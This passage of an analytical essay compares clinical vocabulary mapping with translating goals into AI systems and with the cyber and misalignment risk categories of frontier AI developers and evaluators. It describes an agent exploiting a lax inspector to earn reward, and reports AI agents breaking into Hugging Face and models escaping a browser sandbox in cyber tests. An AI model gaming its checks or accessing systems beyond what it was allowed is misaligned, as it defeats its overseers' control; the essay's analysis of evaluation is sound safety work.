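| 9% | 90 | 100 | Diamonds |

Glass pays better whenever the inspector accepts more than 1/10 of it, because it costs 1/10 as much as diamond. An inspector who catches 89% of the glass reduces the agent's earnings, but the jeweller still gets no diamonds. If glass cost 1/100 as much as diamond, the inspector would have to catch more than 99% of it to make diamond pay better.

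The damage also depends on how much of the exception is available. If the agent could obtain only 50 pieces of glass, it would buy all 50 and spend the other 950 on 95 diamonds, so the jeweller would lose 5% of the diamonds instead of all of them. A mistaken category is most dangerous when the exception is cheap, plentiful and hard to detect, and none of these can be inferred from how often the exception appears in past data.

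Someone watching the agent would soon notice 1,000 pieces of glass and could change the rule. Such supervision is a reasonable defence where mistakes are visible and reversible, and it may deal with most of them. It works less well when the exception looks like the real thing to the person checking, or when the agent encounters it so rarely that nobody sees an example before it matters.

### Where the comparison with clinical maps holds

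The jeweller's category and the merged code for diabetic coma have the same defect, and users of either can return to the original item, keep a finer category or accept the error.

The comparison is weaker for finding and measuring errors. Clinical researchers can apply two vocabularies to the same patients. Developers can similarly show the same images or texts to a person and a model and compare how each sorts them. But they cannot do this for situations that have not happened yet, including those an agent might create while pursuing its goal.

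Clinical categories also have definitions that people can read. A mapper who doubts a concept's name can look up its defining relationships, while a developer who finds a feature inside a model has to infer its meaning from the cases that activate it. A convincing label is weak evidence that the developer has inferred the right meaning. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders produced plausible explanations for the features of language models with random, untrained weights.

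Medicine also has people who know both vocabularies and can explain how they differ, but nobody knows a model's internal categories that well. Language models offer a partial substitute, because they have learned human vocabularies and can discuss a term in ordinary words. But a model's explanation of "diamond" may be correct while some other category controls what the model does.

The largest difference is that a cohort query does not optimize. It selects from existing records, and running it does not change which diseases patients have. This is why Hripcsak and colleagues could measure a small error on past patients and expect it to remain small at the same hospital. Their error rates therefore cannot be used to estimate how well a goal will survive translation into an AI system that acts on it.

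An agent with a goal is more like a hospital that records more illnesses once Medicare pays more for them than like a researcher running a search. The agent may look much more thoroughly than a hospital would for easy ways to satisfy the category.

### Would a richer model solve the problem?

In the examples so far, the system has a cruder category than the person. A capable model may instead have finer categories than ours. It could distinguish diamond from glass better than the jeweller does, so the translation would not have to merge them.

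The theorem about natural latents supports part of this reply. It applies to any latent that accounts for the connection between the two parts, however much extra detail that latent contains. If "diamond" is a natural latent for the jeweller, a more detailed model that makes the same predictions must contain enough information to recover it. In clinical coding, the equivalent would be replacing a human category with a list of finer codes, which loses no information if the definition includes all of them.

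However, information in the model does not automatically become part of its goal. The agent in the example might distinguish the two materials perfectly and still make glass, because the payment depends on "clear cut stone". Better knowledge would even help it find the cheapest stone that the inspector accepts. The developer has to locate the finer concept in the model, check that it is the right one, and connect the goal to it.

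*Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* separates two tasks that this reply tends to conflate. The first is getting a system to understand human goals, which the author expects ordinary progress in AI to mostly achieve. The second is expressing those goals in the concepts of a system that understands the world better than people do, which the author considers harder.

Finer concepts raise the same question as carbon-14. If a model divides "person" or "harm" into a hundred kinds that people have never distinguished, the original goal may not settle which of them count. Including them all is safe only if people would have accepted each one, because an agent that is free to choose will favour whichever is easiest to produce. Developers would need to find the kinds on which people's judgments are likely to differ and ask people about each one before relying on the goal, as mappers do when a single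 old code has several possible targets.

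## Do the safety categories of different AI developers and evaluators match?

The leading AI companies each publish a framework that sorts their models by how much harm they could help cause. Each company wrote its own categories, and in cyber security no two of the definitions compared here match exactly. Outside evaluators test the same models with their own measures, and the public often compares the results by label. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the companies' frameworks have also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

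### Three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber ability. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. A model reaches "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

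- With no human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one level for cyber, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches this level by helping attackers with high-impact attacks enough to raise expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

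Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyber ability influenced the report's conclusions but has no rating of its own. Anthropic's first policy tied levels of capability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

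| | OpenAI High | OpenAI Critical | Google cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the threshold depends on | Automation and scale | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or carrying out new attacks alone | Added expected harm |
| Main evidence | Benchmarks and expert assessments | Benchmarks and expert assessments | Early-warning tests, expert judgment, outside evaluations and monitoring after release |
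| What the company must do | Secure the model, and add safeguards before release or large-scale internal use | Halt development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard | Secure the model, and make a documented safety case before release |

### Grading the definitions as a map

A mapper could grade these categories on SNOMED International's scale, in which a target category is "broader" if it covers more than the source category. The grades below are judgments based on the categories' wording, and another mapper might dispute some.

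| Source | Target | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Google cyber uplift level 1 | Partial overlap | One depends on automation and scale, the other on expected harm |
| OpenAI Critical | Google cyber uplift level 1 | Broader | Google's level would probably include every Critical model and some weaker ones |
| Google cyber uplift level 1 | OpenAI Critical | Narrower | A model can add to severe harm without being able to attack alone |
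| OpenAI High or Critical | Anthropic's rated risks | None | Anthropic does not rate cyber risk separately |
| OpenAI Critical | OpenAI's own "cyber offense" | Broader | The second category includes help for unskilled attackers |

Suppose a model could help a skilled team plan a single devastating attack on a power grid but could not automate anything. It would meet Google's definition but might not meet OpenAI's for High. A model that automated the discovery of many useful but minor flaws could reach High while adding too little expected harm to reach Google's level.

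Google's level would also include OpenAI's Critical models and many of its High ones, although OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development only for Critical models. A regulator who had converted OpenAI's ratings to Google's scheme could not tell which models had triggered that requirement. A regulator converting Google's ratings to OpenAI's scheme would need new tests to decide whether a model at Google's level was High or Critical.

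The last row of the table compares two OpenAI documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines "cyber offense" as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. A model that taught beginners to use known methods could create this risk while staying well below Critical.

Developers may also mean different things by "severe." OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If Google's "severe scale" began at a lower figure, the two companies could agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it had reached a threshold.

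### The same level can lead to different actions

Google recommends that developers protect models at Google's cyber level from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It argues that stronger protection would probably hold back innovation too much, because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage if someone stole the model. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. At its Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

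The consequence of a label also depends on how a company applies its rule. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. It had delayed parts of the development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and concluded that these now reduced the risk of severe harm enough. It had also paused some training for two weeks, but said this was because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader of "halt further development" in the framework might have expected a longer interruption.

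When Google judges whether its safeguards are adequate, its rules let it consider whether a competitor's public model has reached the same capability level with weaker protection, since releasing another such model would then add little risk. To do this, Google has to classify the competitor's model under its own categories. If it treated OpenAI's High rating as equivalent to its own level, it could wrongly conclude that a dangerous ability was already widely available.

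### The tests behind the labels

Two companies could adopt identical definitions and still sort models differently, because they might choose different tests. In December 2025 OpenAI began planning as though each new model might reach its High level of cybersecurity risk. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's evidence included scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, where players break into practice systems. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

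Nine months later OpenAI needed harder tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web code in Chrome. During this test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a well-defended browser and take full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

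An outside evaluator's scale can give a different impression of the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used challenges on real software and hardware, graded from Easy to Elite. The table shows the share of challenges each model solved.

| Grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

"Elite" is the top of Irregular's scale and "Critical" is the top of OpenAI's, but "Elite" describes a kind of challenge and "Critical" describes what a model can do. Irregular's results therefore do not contradict OpenAI's Critical rating, though they would appear to if the two terms were treated as equivalent. Both models also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Either there were too few challenges in each grade to give reliable percentages, or the grades do not match how difficult the challenges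 are for a model.

### A British test and an American label

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, explicitly translated its own test results into a developer's safety category. Its test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network that follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute considered the results to support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

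OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so the test divided the three models the same way OpenAI's labels did. This is useful evidence, though three models from one developer are a small sample. The institute acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different instructions, so the line between the two groups depends partly on how much time and computation the test allows. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

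The institute and OpenAI reached the label in different ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute's results bear on the second condition for Critical, which is carrying out a new attack from a general goal. Most of the evidence that OpenAI described in September concerns the first condition, which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which explains the rating to the public, describes only that ability.

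The two judgments are compatible, because either condition is enough. But "Critical" merges two abilities that call for different defences, so someone who knows only the label cannot tell which danger a model presents. A model that finds unknown flaws in a browser threatens everyone who uses that browser until its maker fixes them. An organisation worried about a model that moves through a network would pay more attention to its internal controls and to detecting intruders.

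Several details also make the match between the test and the second condition less than exact:

- **Starting point.** A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, much as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. If "from start to finish" includes breaking in from outside, the test left out part of the attack. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.
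- **Defenders.** The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it. Whether that counts as a well-defended target is a matter of judgment.
- **Size.** The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is appropriate because OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do, and the company judges its safeguards separately. It would mislead only a reader who takes "Critical" to mean that the public version would carry out such attacks on request.

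The institute's support is weaker than an independent rating would be, because the institute was checking an answer OpenAI had already published. OpenAI had announced three months earlier that Astra was Critical. Similarly, clinical reviewers who check a colleague's finished map tend to agree more often than people who work separately.

In April, the AI Security Institute concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had completed an easier range, could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own after someone had gained access to them. This ordinary-language description includes the starting point and the strength of the defences, which are lost when a test result is reduced to a one-word level.

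### Two reasons for a rating of "low"

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Three researchers at METR, an independent evaluator, gave the same rating as their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They based it mainly on the models' limited abilities and put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

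Anthropic's argument has eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, that known misalignment would do little harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases considered. METR's researchers thought the evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

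The difference matters when a company releases a stronger model. In a simplified, invented example, the chance of a catastrophe is the product of the chances that the model can cause one, that it would try, and that the safeguards would fail. Two assessors reach the same overall chance for the current model, then estimate the risk from a much more capable one.

| | Assessor who trusts the training and safeguards | Assessor who relies on limited ability |
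|---|---|---|
| Able to cause a catastrophe | 50% | 1% |
| Would try | 2% | 20% |
| Safeguards would fail | 10% | 50% |
| **Risk now** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** |
| Risk if the chance of being able rises to 90% | 0.18% | 9% |

Both assessors would call the present risk low. With the new model, the first assessor's estimate less than doubles, while the second's rises ninetyfold. Someone who had recorded the three separate estimates could have predicted that the assessors would disagree, but someone who had recorded only the shared label could not.

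The review's independence was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. A summary that reported only the agreement on risk would omit the finding most relevant to what Anthropic should prepare for next.

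Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards, while OpenAI's "Critical" describes a model's ability before them. The same model could therefore be Critical under OpenAI's scheme and low-risk under Anthropic's. Google assesses risk both before and after safeguards, and calls the two "inherent" and "residual" risk. A comparison between companies has to match the stage of the assessment, before or after safeguards, as well as its subject.

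### Which harms have a category at all

The companies also divide up the dangers differently. The table compares the areas that each framework or report covers.

| Danger | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Thresholds shared with nuclear and radiological weapons | Rated |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study, no threshold | Thresholds shared with biological and chemical weapons | Not rated separately |
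| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds | One threshold | Not rated separately |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs | None | One exploratory threshold | Not rated |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Rated |
| Misaligned behaviour | Several related abilities under study | One lower-level threshold | Rated |

Each of OpenAI's three main categories has a counterpart in Google's scheme, but their meanings match less closely. Google puts nuclear and biological weapons in one category, so a report that a model had reached a level in that category would not show which kind of weapon it could help with. For automated AI research, OpenAI's High level compares the model to an assistant for each of its researchers, with 2024 as the baseline. Google's first level applies when AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates. A company short of computing power could give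 every researcher such an assistant and barely speed up progress, so a model could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google's.

These categories cover only the most severe dangers. Companies also have policies on ordinary harmful requests, and filters that enforce them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures measure refusals of what OpenAI prohibits, so a company with a different policy could not use them to predict how well Astra would follow that policy.

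OpenAI's prohibitions also depend on the user. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that seem riskier, while approved security specialists can get help that others cannot. A test set that labels each request as allowed or forbidden without describing the user omits information needed to apply the policy. Maps between clinical coding systems have the same problem when the right code depends on a patient's age.

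In an invented example, company A prohibits 200 of 1,000 requests and company B prohibits 150, with 120 prohibited by both. A's filter follows A's policy perfectly but is tested against B's policy.

| Measure | Scored by A's policy | Scored by B's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests that the policy prohibits | 200 of 200 (100%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Prohibited requests that the filter blocks | 200 of 200 (100%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
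| Mistakes | 0 | 110 |

All 110 mistakes come from the difference between the policies. In a real test, some would also come from the filter and some from the people who labelled the requests, since two people can apply the same policy differently. To separate these causes, researchers would need to have several people label the same requests under each policy. Otherwise, they cannot tell how much of a drop in a filter's score on another company's data is due to the filter.

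Standards bodies try to connect such schemes with crosswalks, which are tables linking the parts of one document to those of another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, has published crosswalks between its AI Risk Management Framework and other standards. A crosswalk shows that two clauses deal with the same subject, but not that they require the same thing. Assessors could measure the difference directly with an equivalent of dual coding, in which they examine the same organisations under both documents and count how often an organisation that satisfies one clause fails its counterpart.

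### One set of categories or several?

Shared categories would make some safety measures work better. Google notes that several of its measures protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt similar ones, because an attacker can switch to whichever model has the weakest protection. Developers can't easily coordinate these measures when each company defines its risk levels differently. A regulator also needs common terms to apply a single rule fairly to every company. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, and the industry consortium MLCommons maintains a shared list of hazards for testing chatbots.

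One reason to keep several schemes is that each covers something others leave out. If every developer had adopted Anthropic's list of threats, none would have a cyber threshold, and OpenAI's list would have left them all without one for manipulation. Using different methods can also expose weak arguments, as when METR accepted Anthropic's rating but not most of its reasons. A shared threshold could also become obsolete quickly. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer, but two models solved it the first time they were tested.

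Companies could keep their own thresholds and still share the facts they use to apply them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies describe each cyber threat by the attacker, the weakness exploited, the techniques, the stage of the attack and the estimated impact. Evaluators could record each test in the same way, adding the model's starting access, the defences, the budget, the safeguards and any human help. Each developer could then apply its own definition to the same record, just as a hospital that keeps its original codes can apply a new map to old patient records.

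This would be much easier than agreeing on a common scheme. But detailed accounts of successful attacks can help attackers, so evaluators would have to share some of the record privately, and the public would still see mainly the labels.

The AI Security Institute expects to test other developers' models in future. If it tests them all on the same range under the same conditions, it could compare the results with each company's own rating. The results would also show whether a model that one developer calls High can do the same things as a model that another developer places at its own threshold, which readers cannot tell from the definitions alone.
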